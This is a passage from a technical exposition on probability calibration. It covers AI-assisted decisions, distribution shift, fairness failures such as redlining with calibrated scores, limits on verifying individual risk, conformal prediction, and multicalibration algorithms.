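The model is calibrated, and on average the patients the doctor thinks are more likely to be ill are ill more often. If both kinds of error have a loss of 1, the best rule treats the patients in the 60% and 90% cells, with an average loss of 0.25 per patient. But a sensible doctor who treats one patient will also treat any patient whom both the doctor and the model consider at least as likely to be ill. The best rule that meets this condition treats only the patients in the 90% cell, and its average loss is 0.30.

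Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a doctor rational. The word is slightly odd, since a doctor who knew the table would do better to break the pattern. They mean that doctors are unlikely to discover that they should trust the model less when it is more confident.

The problem disappears if the chance of illness never falls when the doctor's or the model's confidence rises. This property is called alignment. Calibrating the model separately at each level of the doctor's confidence, which treats that confidence as another covariate, provably guarantees alignment.

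Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. The model's advice helped people on all four, but people with advice beat the model alone only at recognizing cities, which was also the best aligned task. For paintings, people scored 0.73 alone and 0.82 with advice, while the model scored 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks differ in many other ways, so these results can't show that alignment made the difference, and the researchers themselves urge caution.

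In a follow-up experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*) had 703 people play a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. The player then saw an AI's probability of red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, because at each stated probability half the piles held more red cards than that probability implied and half held fewer, by the same amount.

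In the badly aligned version, the game tended to show players too few red cards from piles with more red than the AI stated, and too many from the other piles. Players whose first guess was wrong switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned versions than in this one. But the versions also differed in how misleading the players' own cards were, which may explain part of the difference. A cleaner comparison kept the biased selection of cards and recalibrated the AI at each level of the players' confidence. This removed nearly half of the worst misalignment but improved the final guesses by only about 2 points.

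People might also learn from experience how to combine their own confidence with the model's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. With $m$ levels of human confidence, $k$ levels of model confidence and $T$ decisions, the loss can be of order $\sqrt{mkT}$ for any learner. Under perfect alignment, a simple method reduces it to at most order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$. For example, with 3 levels of human confidence and 100 levels of model confidence, a learner would otherwise have 300 combinations to learn, but under alignment needs only one threshold for each of the 3 human levels. The result assumes that the learner finds out the outcome whichever decision they make, which isn't true of a bank that refuses a loan and so can't see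 whether the applicant would have repaid.

### When the mix of cases changes

The decision argument also assumes that the cases a user will meet resemble those in the calibration check. Suppose the cancer model moves to a clinic where patients without the blood marker make up 90% of cases instead of half. The risks of 1.0 and 0.2 have not changed, but the share of patients with cancer is now

$$0.1 \times 1.0 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28.$$

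The model still predicts 0.6. If treating a patient unnecessarily and failing to treat one who needs it are equally bad, a clinic that trusts this prediction treats everybody, with an average loss of 0.72 per patient. The average loss would be 0.28 if it treated nobody and 0.18 if it used the marker to decide.

Calibration given the covariates survives such a change. Let $w(x)$ be the number of times more common that cases with covariates $x$ are in the new population than in the old. Among cases with prediction $s$, the new frequency of the event is

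$$\frac{E[w(X)\,Q(X) \mid f(X)=s]}{E[w(X) \mid f(X)=s]}.$$

If $f = Q$, then $Q(X)$ equals $s$ for every case in the group, and the fraction is $s$ whatever the weights are. Calibration given the prediction guarantees this only if the weights depend on nothing but the prediction. It would survive if a clinic received more patients with high scores, for example, but not if it received more without the marker. (Models calibrated within many groups are in between.)

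If the group keeps its share of all cases, so that the weights average 1 within it, the frequency changes by the covariance between $w$ and $Q$. The size of this change is at most the standard deviation of the weights times the square root of the grouping loss at that prediction. For the cancer model, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the limit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which equals the actual fall from 0.60 to 0.28. If a model has little grouping loss, its calibration is therefore fairly safe even when the population changes a good deal.

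All this assumes that the risks given the covariates stay the same. If a new treatment changes those risks, a model that was right for every patient becomes wrong too. Even calibration given the covariates in the old population doesn't ensure correct predictions for kinds of patient who never appeared in it.

Sometimes predictions change the population. Suppose the insurer charges everybody 5, and a rival offers the customers who cost 2 a price of 3. Those customers leave, and the rest cost 8 on average but still pay 5. The price of 5 is no longer calibrated, because the rival used information that the insurer ignored. Charging each group its own average cost of 2, 6 or 10 would still cover costs whoever left.

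### Redlining with calibrated scores

So far, we have considered only the losses of whoever uses the predictions. The people the predictions are about may also have a claim to accuracy, and a lender that is content with being right on average can seriously wrong some applicants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to black applicants without appearing to. Black applicants live mostly in neighbourhoods with high default rates, while within each neighbourhood black and white applicants default equally often. The bank bases its risk scores on the zip code and ignores everything else. With some invented numbers, and a rule of lending only when the risk is below 10%:

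| Neighbourhood | Good credit history (4% default) | Poor credit history (36% default) | Score for everyone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 7 in 8 applicants | 1 in 8 applicants | 8% | Lend |
| South | 1 in 2 applicants | 1 in 2 applicants | 20% | Refuse |

Both scores are calibrated overall and among black and white applicants separately, so they pass even a check that uses race and the prediction together. Yet the bank refuses southerners who default 4% of the time and lends to northerners who default 36% of the time. The bank loses money because it turns away good customers. Corbett-Davies and Goel connect the example to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood, and note that an inexperienced designer could get the same result by accident.

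(Their own definition of calibration requires only that black and white applicants with the same score default equally often. Scores can satisfy it without matching the observed frequencies, but the bank's scores satisfy both definitions.)

Pooling can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a court official who ignores the information that separates risky white defendants from safe ones. If white defendants' average risk is below the detention threshold, all of them go free, even though the official uses a single threshold and the scores are calibrated.

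In other cases a check by group does find the problem. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, did not take gender into account. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who relied on the score would detain some women who were less dangerous than men the judge released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

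Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including gender where it helps, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Not everyone will want this in every setting. For example, a public health insurer may deliberately charge healthy and sick people the same premium, and then it only needs calibration given the price. But we can't decide who should pay for whom by checking calibration.

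The prequential principle seriously handicaps an auditor who suspects a lender. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a survey, points out that nobody can identify this kind of manipulation from scores and outcomes alone. Some auditors can also see the covariates. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines an online lender's prices with access to every covariate in its underwriting model. It tests whether loans to different groups were equally profitable, as they should be if the prices reflect the risks, and concludes that the lender's algorithm systematically benefited black borrowers and men.

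An auditor who compared profits would not catch the bank that uses only zip codes, because its loans in the north are equally profitable for both races. Access to every covariate in the bank's model wouldn't help either, since the zip code is the only one. The auditor would need the credit histories that the bank chose to ignore.

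## Can calibration be verified for every combination of covariates?

An auditor who has every relevant covariate can check a model completely by comparing its predictions with the outcomes at each value of $X$, but only if each value occurs many times. In the rainy town the only covariate is yesterday's weather, so a few years of records are enough. A hospital record with an age, a dozen laboratory values and a scan almost never occurs twice, so a model that uses such records can't be checked this way.

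Suppose a model gives every patient a 50% risk of some complication, half the patients develop it, and no two patients have the same record. Two very different worlds could produce these data:

- In the random world, every patient's true risk is 50%, so the model is right about everyone.
- In the fixed world, a fair coin settled each patient's outcome in advance. Given the record, the true risk is 0% for half the patients and 100% for the other half, so the model is off by 50 percentage points for everyone.

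Ten patients have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. If we don't know how the coins fell, each sequence has a probability of 1/1,024 in both worlds. The model will therefore pass any test that uses only the records and the outcomes equally often in both. A larger sample doesn't help, because each new patient adds one more fair coin toss in both worlds.

The argument becomes exact if patients are drawn at random from a list of a billion different records, each with its own fixed outcome. In a sample of 1,000 patients, the chance that some record appears more than once is about 1 in 2,000, and a longer list makes that chance as small as we like. The proofs in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) and related papers use long finite lists of this kind.

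### Refuting a model and confirming it

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) proves a general version for numerical outcomes. It calls a forecaster individually calibrated if the PIT value (the predicted cumulative probability at the outcome) is uniformly distributed at every covariate value, not just on average. A forecaster who gives a single distribution for each case can achieve this only by giving the true one.

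The theorem assumes that no single covariate value has positive probability. If a pass-or-fail test on a finite sample passes a certain forecaster 95% of the time, there is another possible distribution of the data under which it passes the same forecaster at least as often, even though the forecasts are badly wrong in practically every case. So a test that passes bad forecasters at most 5% of the time also passes a perfect forecaster at most 5% of the time.

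"Badly wrong" here means that the distribution of the PIT value is at least 1/4 away from uniform, measured by the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The threshold is 1/4 because each record's outcome is certain in the fixed world. The PIT value for a given record is then always the same number $u$, and its distance from uniform is $u^2/2 + (1-u)^2/2$, which is never less than 1/4.

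The theorem doesn't prevent a test from finding errors. The cancer model gave a risk of 0.6 to the 500 patients with the blood marker, and all of them had cancer. A clear failure like this in a large group refutes the claim that the model is right at every covariate value, because its predictions would then also be right on average in any group chosen beforehand. However, no number of successes confirms the claim. In the fixed world, a checker could pick any group of 10,000 patients without looking at their outcomes, and the share with the complication would nearly always be within 1 percentage point of 50%. The model would pass for men, women and people over 60 while being wrong about every patient. Johnson and colleagues note the same asymmetry for grouping loss, which we can bound from below but hardly from above.

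Undetectable errors as irregular as those in the fixed world may not matter much in practice. Because the coins fell independently, nobody who learns only from data on past patients can do better than 50% on the next one. An error is more worrying if it is regular enough for somebody to learn, like the effect of the blood marker, but involves a covariate that the checker didn't think to examine.

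### Intervals for the true probability

We could ask for an interval instead of a yes-or-no verdict, for example that a patient's true risk $Q(X)$ is between 40% and 60%. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied how short such intervals can be if they must contain $Q(X)$ at least 95% of the time for every distribution of the data. This requirement is fairly weak because it only has to hold on average over patients.

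Barber proved that if no covariate value has a positive probability, such an interval must also contain the outcome at least 95% of the time. Since the outcome is 0 or 1, the interval must usually include one of those values. This is because in the fixed world the true probability is the outcome, so an interval that contains one contains the other. The data look the same in both worlds, so the method must produce the same intervals in the random world. If the true probabilities differ between patients, the same argument works with a biased coin for each patient.

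This puts a lower limit on the average length. If everyone's true probability is $q \le 1/2$ and the intervals may miss with probability $\alpha < 1/2$, the limit is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2q} \ \text{ if } q > \alpha, \qquad \frac{q}{2\alpha} \ \text{ if } q \le \alpha.$$

For 95% intervals, this gives:

| True probability for everyone | Shortest possible average length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.88 |
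| 10% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.10 |

The sample size does not appear in the formula, so even unlimited data would not shorten the intervals. When the true probability is 50%, one optimal method gives the interval from 0% to 100% to a random 95% of patients and an empty interval to the rest, which requires no data. The intervals are shorter for rare events, but only because the true probability is close to zero. Barber also constructed a method that approaches the limit whenever large samples allow a good estimate of $Q$, so the limit can't be raised.

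The interval for a conditional mean must have infinite average length when the outcome is a number with no upper bound. Suppose one patient in a million costs so much to treat that the average cost doubles. A sample of 1,000 patients has only a 0.1% chance of including such a patient, so the sample cannot rule out such patients. A median is less sensitive to extreme cases, but *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* shows that finding the conditional median without assumptions is as hard as predicting the outcome.

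### Conformal prediction and conditional coverage

If predicting the outcome is the easier task, we might settle for an interval that contains the outcome. Conformal prediction produces such intervals from any model. In the common "split" version, we fit the model to one part of the data, apply it to, say, 99 other cases, and sort the 99 absolute errors. For 95% intervals, we take the 95th smallest error and go that far above and below each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the outcome falls within the interval at least 95% of the time. This requires no other assumption and holds even if the model is poor, although the intervals are then wide.

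The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is the average over all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the doctor's intervals could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% coverage if they are right for everyone else.

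A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which means coverage of at least 95% at every covariate value. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. A method with this guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every covariate value that has zero probability of recurring, so the doctor would have to say that blood pressure may change by any amount. In classification, the prediction set must include each class at least 95% of the time, so with ten classes the set contains at least 9.5 on average. Vovk points out that the result doesn't apply to a covariate value with positive probability, because a method can then use only the earlier cases with exactly that value.

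Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage easily meet it. They miss at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if all the misses fall in one group with a tenth of the population, coverage there is still 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions, essentially no method can meet the requirement with shorter intervals. How much wider these intervals are than 95% intervals depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors have a normal distribution with the same variance for everyone, the intervals are 43% wider, which many users could accept. Extending the requirement to groups as small as 1% of the population makes them 78% wider, and with more frequent extreme errors the increase can be much larger.

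The impossibility comes from requiring coverage in every possible group, including groups no one could describe. A method can guarantee coverage for a modest list of groups chosen in advance. Recent papers such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) study weaker conditions that could still be useful.

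### What clinical statisticians aim for instead

Medical researchers reached a similar position by a more practical route. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, argue that calibration given the covariates is desirable for decisions about individuals but unrealistic, and that aiming for it encourages overly complex models. They set out four levels of calibration and how to check each one:

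| Level | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average risk equals the event rate | Compare the two numbers |
| Weak | Risks are neither too high or low overall nor too extreme or too timid | Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk, and see whether the intercept is 0 and the slope 1 |
| Moderate | Calibration given the prediction | Draw a smooth calibration curve |
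| Strong | Calibration given the covariates | Compare the risk with the event rate for every covariate pattern |

(The log-odds of a risk $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A slope below 1 means that high risks are too high and low risks too low.) They recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for the weak level, and at least 200 of each for the moderate level.

A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows how quickly strong calibration becomes impractical to verify. They used four covariates with three values each, which gives 81 patterns, and fitted a model of exactly the right form. When they tested it on 100 patients, many patterns contained a single patient, so the observed event rate in those patterns was 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients for fitting and another 10,000 for testing, observed event rates still differed visibly from predicted risks. Each pattern had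 only about 123 test patients on average, so chance alone moves a typical event rate by 4 or 5 percentage points. With 10 million patients for each step, the results were nearly perfect. Twenty such covariates would give about 3.5 billion patterns.

Van Calster and colleagues also give four reasons why a model will rarely be strongly calibrated, whether or not anyone can check it:

- The model must have the right mathematical form, and the true form is unknown or may not exist.
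- Models fitted to limited data tend to give risks that are too extreme.
- Every curved effect and every interaction between covariates must be right.
- Doctors and laboratories measure covariates with error, and the error can differ between hospitals.

These are good reasons not to expect perfection, but a model might still come within a few points of the true risk for most patients. Moderate calibration is also not always as good for decisions as knowing the true risk. In Van Calster and colleagues' own simulation, the true model led to better decisions than a recalibrated one.

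### Assuming that similar cases have similar risks

In the fixed world, where each patient's outcome is already determined, the risk must jump between 0% and 100% among patients with almost identical records. Most people would find this implausible, and ruling out such jumps makes a check possible. For example, if the risk depends only on age and changes by at most 1 percentage point per year, we can pool patients aged 60 to 62 and estimate each patient's risk to within 2 percentage points, plus chance error.

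How much this helps depends on the strength of the assumption and the number of covariates. Barber lists typical error rates for estimates of $Q$ from $n$ cases with $d$ covariates. The last two columns are worked out from these rates:

| Assumption | Typical error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it, 1 covariate | Data needed to halve it, 10 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct parametric model, such as logistic regression | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | 4 times as much | 4 times as much |
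| $Q$ is smooth | $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ | 6 times | 128 times |
| $Q$ changes at a limited rate | $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The situation may be better than the last column indicates if the covariates vary together. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, but if realistic photographs differ in far fewer independent ways, that smaller number can replace $d$.

Similar assumptions make conditional coverage possible. Vovk cites useful intervals with exact conditional coverage under a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman constructed intervals whose conditional coverage approaches the target level as the sample grows, if the distribution is regular enough, but there is no guarantee of how close it is at a given sample size.

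The data can't confirm the smoothness assumption either. Whatever the true $Q$ is, a world where the outcomes were settled in advance by tossing biased coins would produce the same kind of data, and in that world $Q$ is not smooth at all. A check that relies on smoothness is still useful, but its conclusion is only as believable as the assumption. Zhao and colleagues add that such assumptions become less useful as the number of covariates grows.

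### Several outcomes for the same case

Repeated outcomes for the same input can replace the assumption. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that states a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast for every X-ray in a set. Two doctors who label each scan independently will disagree on about half of the scans if all are ambiguous, but on none if half clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half clearly show that it isn't.

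More generally, let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two independent outcomes for the same case. Then

$$E[(Y_1 - f(X))(Y_2 - f(X)) \mid X] = (Q(X) - f(X))^2.$$

The average product of the two errors therefore equals the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, even though we never observe $Q$. For the X-rays, this average is 0 if all the scans are ambiguous and 0.25 if all are clear.

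With pairs, we can bound the hidden error from above as well as below. Johnson and colleagues used this to construct intervals for the true probability that hold without assumptions about $Q$. They note that Barber's impossibility result doesn't apply to paired data.

The intervals are valid only on average over cases, and they can be wide. Even if the average product over 10,000 pairs of X-ray labels were exactly zero, chance error would allow a mean squared error of about 0.004, or a typical error of 6 percentage points. One scan in 20 could then be off by 29 points.

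Johnson and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of labels, so that a network can estimate its own squared error. They tested this on small photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled, where the task was to predict the share of people choosing each class. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. These figures are sums over all the classes:

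| Method | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among eight ordinary networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

In the harder version, the eight networks' actual error nearly tripled, but their estimate of it did not change. Their ordinary calibration error was 0.03 in both versions, so a standard check would not have revealed the problem.

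Ahdritz and colleagues extended the idea from pairs to any number $k$ of labels per case. Their models predict a mixture, for example that half the scans with this prediction certainly need a cast and half certainly don't. The error in the mixture shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, but the number of cases their simplest method needs grows exponentially with $k$. Even a perfect mixture describes only the group of scans that receive the same prediction, so a patient could learn from it that their scan can be read with certainty, but not whether they need a cast.

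Ahdritz and colleagues accept that the method can't be used for health outcomes that occur only once per patient, and they consider this limit inherent to the task. Using doctors' opinions instead would test whether the model predicts what doctors would say. If all doctors tend to misread the same scans, a model could pass this test and still be wrong about which bones need a cast.

### Randomized forecasts

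Zhao and colleagues also got around their impossibility theorem by letting the forecaster randomize. A randomized forecaster may state a different distribution each time someone asks about the same case. Individual calibration then requires the PIT value to be uniformly distributed at every covariate value, over both the forecaster's random choices and the outcome. One can verify a sufficient condition for this with a finite sample, and Zhao and colleagues turned that condition into a training objective.

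But this kind of individual calibration means much less. Suppose an outcome always lies between 0 and 100. A forecaster draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, then announces a probability of $u$ that the outcome is below 0 and $1-u$ that it is above 100. The PIT value is always $u$, which is uniform for every case, so the forecaster is individually calibrated even though every forecast gives all its probability to impossible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks have trivial solutions, so they also train for sharpness. They also point out that averaging several of a forecaster's random forecasts for the same case destroys individual calibration.

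Randomizing does help against systematic errors. On a crime dataset, models trained this way had lower calibration error within protected groups, even though the training didn't use the groups. In a simulated game where customers exploited a bank's mistakes about credit risk, the bank lost less money, because random errors don't always favour the same customers and so are harder to exploit. But the guarantee applies across the random predictions a model could give, not to the one a patient receives, so it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether 50% is the right risk.

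### Does an individual have a true probability?

The argument so far assumes that each patient has a true risk, though we may be unable to find it. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that such a risk exists. Dawid's objection to a "true" probability of rain applies even more strongly to people. Van Calster and colleagues accept that strong calibration depends on which covariates are in the model.

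Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Somebody chooses which features of a situation to consider and a rule for turning them into a number. One example, which Dawid discussed in 2017, is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and doctors who categorized women differently could have given a different number. Höltgen thinks the same is true of games of chance. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual equal odds, using information about the wheel that other gamblers ignored.

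In Höltgen's account, predictions are useful if they add up to the actual total in each set of cases that matters to a decision. Suppose a bank makes 100 small loans, on which a default costs £1,000, and 100 large ones, on which it costs £10,000. The bank predicts a 10% default rate for both and so expects to lose £110,000. If 5 small and 15 large loans default, the total of 20 is as predicted, but the bank loses £155,000. If the predictions had been right for each size of loan, the expected loss would have equalled the actual loss. Höltgen proves this in general for sets of cases with equal stakes, without referring to any borrower's true probability.

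The choice between this view and the more common one matters only in some cases. When two doctors can read the same scan, the difference between ambiguous and clear scans shows up in the data, so it is hard to dismiss as just a matter of description. When an outcome happens only once, as with one woman's cancer, no observation could show whether her risk given everything about her was 87% or was already 0% or 100%. Even if a true individual risk exists, we can't measure it without assumptions such as smoothness. On either view, doctors can check whether the cancer rate among women with the mutation and a particular family history differs from 87%, because there are enough such women to count.

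## What can be guaranteed for many groups at once?

No amount of data can confirm that a model is right for every patient, but a few thousand outcomes can show whether it is calibrated for women over 60, for smokers, or for patients with a particular blood marker. Multicalibration requires calibration given the prediction to hold approximately within every group on a list, which may be long and include overlapping groups.

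### The definition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a single group $S$ and sort its members into cells, where a cell holds the members who receive the same prediction $v$. The model is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if, after we set aside at most a share $\alpha$ of the members, the average prediction in every cell is within $\alpha$ of the average true probability:

$$\big|\,E[\,f(X) - Q(X) \mid X \in S',\ f(X) = v\,]\,\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } v.$$

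Here $S'$ is what remains of $S$. The model is $\alpha$-multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal{C}$ if this holds for every group in $\mathcal{C}$.

We may set aside only members in small cells, since nobody can check a prediction that only three patients received. To use the definition in an algorithm, we sort predictions into bins of width $\lambda$ and ignore any cell with less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group. There are $1/\lambda$ bins, so the ignored cells together hold at most a share $\alpha$ of the group. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, we may ignore cells with less than 1% of the group, and together these hold at most 10% of it. In every other cell, the tolerance applies to the cell's own average. If we measured errors against the whole population instead, a model could give a group's members many slightly different predictions, making each cell too small for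 its error to count.

In practice, one medical trial, *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, allowed a gap of 1 percentage point and ignored cells with less than 0.1% of the sample.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which groups $\mathcal{C}$ contains. If the only group is the whole population, multicalibration is approximate calibration given the prediction, and with a few groups it is ordinary group calibration. If $\mathcal{C}$ contained every possible set of people, multicalibration would require predictions close to the true probability for everyone, which no one can learn from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim for a collection between these extremes, such as all groups that a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree can pick out.

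Hébert-Johnson and colleagues justify this with a story about an auditor. After the loans have ended, the auditor points to a set of borrowers who repaid more often than the lender predicted. The lender may have overlooked something, or these borrowers may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the lender responsible only for sets that somebody could have picked out efficiently from the data beforehand.

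### Correcting one cell at a time

Their algorithm for achieving multicalibration is simple:

1. Go through every group and every bin of predictions. In each cell that is large enough, compare the average outcome with the average prediction.
2. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in the cell by the difference, but not below 0 or above 1.
3. Repeat with the new predictions until no cell fails.

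At the end, all cases in the same bin get the bin's average prediction.

The cancer model gives everyone a risk of 0.6, but the true risk is 1.0 for the half of patients with the blood marker and 0.2 for the rest. The mean squared distance from the true risk is therefore 0.16. Suppose $\mathcal{C}$ contains two groups, all patients and the patients with the marker. The first update raises the predictions for patients with the marker to 1.0, which cuts the distance by 0.08. Only the patients without the marker still have a prediction of 0.6, and 20% of them have cancer, so the check on the whole population fails at 0.6. The second update lowers their predictions to 0.2, which removes the remaining 0.08. The algorithm doesn't need a separate group for patients without the marker, because the first update leaves them as the only patients with a prediction of 0.6.

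With overlapping groups, an update can undo part of an earlier one. Recall the two towns with a mountain range between them, where the forecaster says 40% in east wind and 60% in west wind. The true chance of rain is 60% and 40% in town A, and 20% and 80% in town B. Let the groups be the two towns and the two winds:

| Update | Days corrected | Old forecast | New forecast | Mean squared distance from the truth |
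|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.040 |
| 1 | Town A, forecast 40% | 40% | 60% | 0.030 |
| 2 | Town A, forecast 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.025 |
| 3 | Town B, forecast 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.015 |
| 4 | Town B, forecast 60% | 60% | 80% | 0.005 |
| 5 | East wind, forecast 50% | 50% | 60% | 0.0025 |
| 6 | West wind, forecast 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |

After the first update, the forecast is 60% on every day in town A, which is right in east wind and wrong in west wind. It rains there on half the days, so the second update changes all these forecasts to 50%, which makes the east-wind ones wrong again. If $\mathcal{C}$ contained only the two towns, the algorithm would stop after the fourth update. The forecasts would then be multicalibrated, but still 10 points off on every day in town A. With the wind groups included, two more updates bring the forecasts to the true probabilities, even though no group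 in $\mathcal{C}$ combines a town with a wind direction.

### Why the corrections come to an end

The distance in the last column falls at every step, and this is always so. Suppose a cell holds a share $\beta$ of the population and its true probabilities are higher than the predictions by $\delta$ on average. Adding $\delta$ to the predictions reduces the mean squared distance by

$$\beta\,E\big[(Q-f)^2 - (Q-f-\delta)^2 \mid \text{cell}\big] = \beta\,(2\delta \cdot \delta - \delta^2) = \beta\delta^2.$$

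For patients with the blood marker, this is 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. Limiting predictions to the range from 0 to 1 can only help, because the true probabilities lie in that range.

The algorithm makes an update only if $|\delta|$ is greater than $\alpha$. If every group holds at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, every cell it considers holds at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma$, so each update reduces the distance by at least $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$. The distance is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most

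$$\frac{1}{\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}$$

updates. When the algorithm has to estimate the averages from data, the limit is a constant multiple of this. With $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ all at 0.1, the formula gives 100,000. That would take a run of updates that each correct the smallest permitted cell by the smallest permitted amount.

We can't observe the distance from the truth, but the expected Brier score is this distance plus the irreducible loss, so each update lowers both by the same amount. Multicalibration therefore need not make a model less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any starting model there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the truth exceeds the starting model's by less than $6\alpha$. This small allowance covers the tolerance and the final rounding.

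### How much data it takes

With a limited sample, the algorithm can overfit. Each update depends on the data and changes which cases share a cell, so later checks are no longer independent of the outcomes they use. Drawing a new sample for every update would solve this but waste data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead add noise to the comparisons, using methods from differential privacy that limit how much the result can depend on any single case. The algorithm then needs on the order of

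$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}$$

cases. The number of groups matters little, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles the requirement. But halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and the running time still grows in proportion to the number of groups.

Later researchers greatly reduced the cost of accuracy. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the best possible method needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, up to slowly growing factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest ECE in any group after multiplying by the group's share of the population. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, worked out the cost of the weaker combination of overall calibration and correct group averages, which is enough for many of the same uses. The last column follows from the exponents:

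| Guarantee | Cases needed grow like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration given the prediction | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictions | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 6 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictions | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 6 times |
| Multicalibration, best method | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |

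The exponents for calibrated multiaccuracy apply when the number of groups is moderate. The first row needs few cases because a forecaster who estimates the base rate and always states it is calibrated. The rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is unavoidable even with a single covariate and a risk that only rises with it, as long as the list of groups grows a little as the target error shrinks. For a fixed list, one can sort people by which groups they belong to and estimate the average outcome for each combination. This needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, but 20 overlapping groups can have over a million combinations.

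Multiplying by the group's share weakens the guarantee for small groups. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, a group that makes up 1% of the population can still have an ECE of 0.5. The original definition avoids this weakness but requires more data as the smallest group shrinks.

The first methods to reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ gave randomized predictions, so two patients with identical records could receive different risk estimates. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give a method that uses about as much data and always makes the same prediction for the same record.

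Some lists of groups are too long to go through, such as all the groups that small decision trees can define. The algorithm then needs a learning method that finds the worst group without trying each one, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for some collections, finding it is as hard as a notoriously difficult learning problem. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes such a method is available and shows that $\varepsilon^{-3}$ is still achievable, with some added overhead for complex collections.

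Okoroafor also finds that auditing a model can be harder than training one. For some collections of groups, one can efficiently learn a multicalibrated model, but even approximating the multicalibration error of a given model is NP-hard. The error in a group is the sum of the absolute gaps at all prediction levels. With 20 levels, there are about a million patterns of "too high" and "too low", and the worst group may differ for each.

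### Many classes

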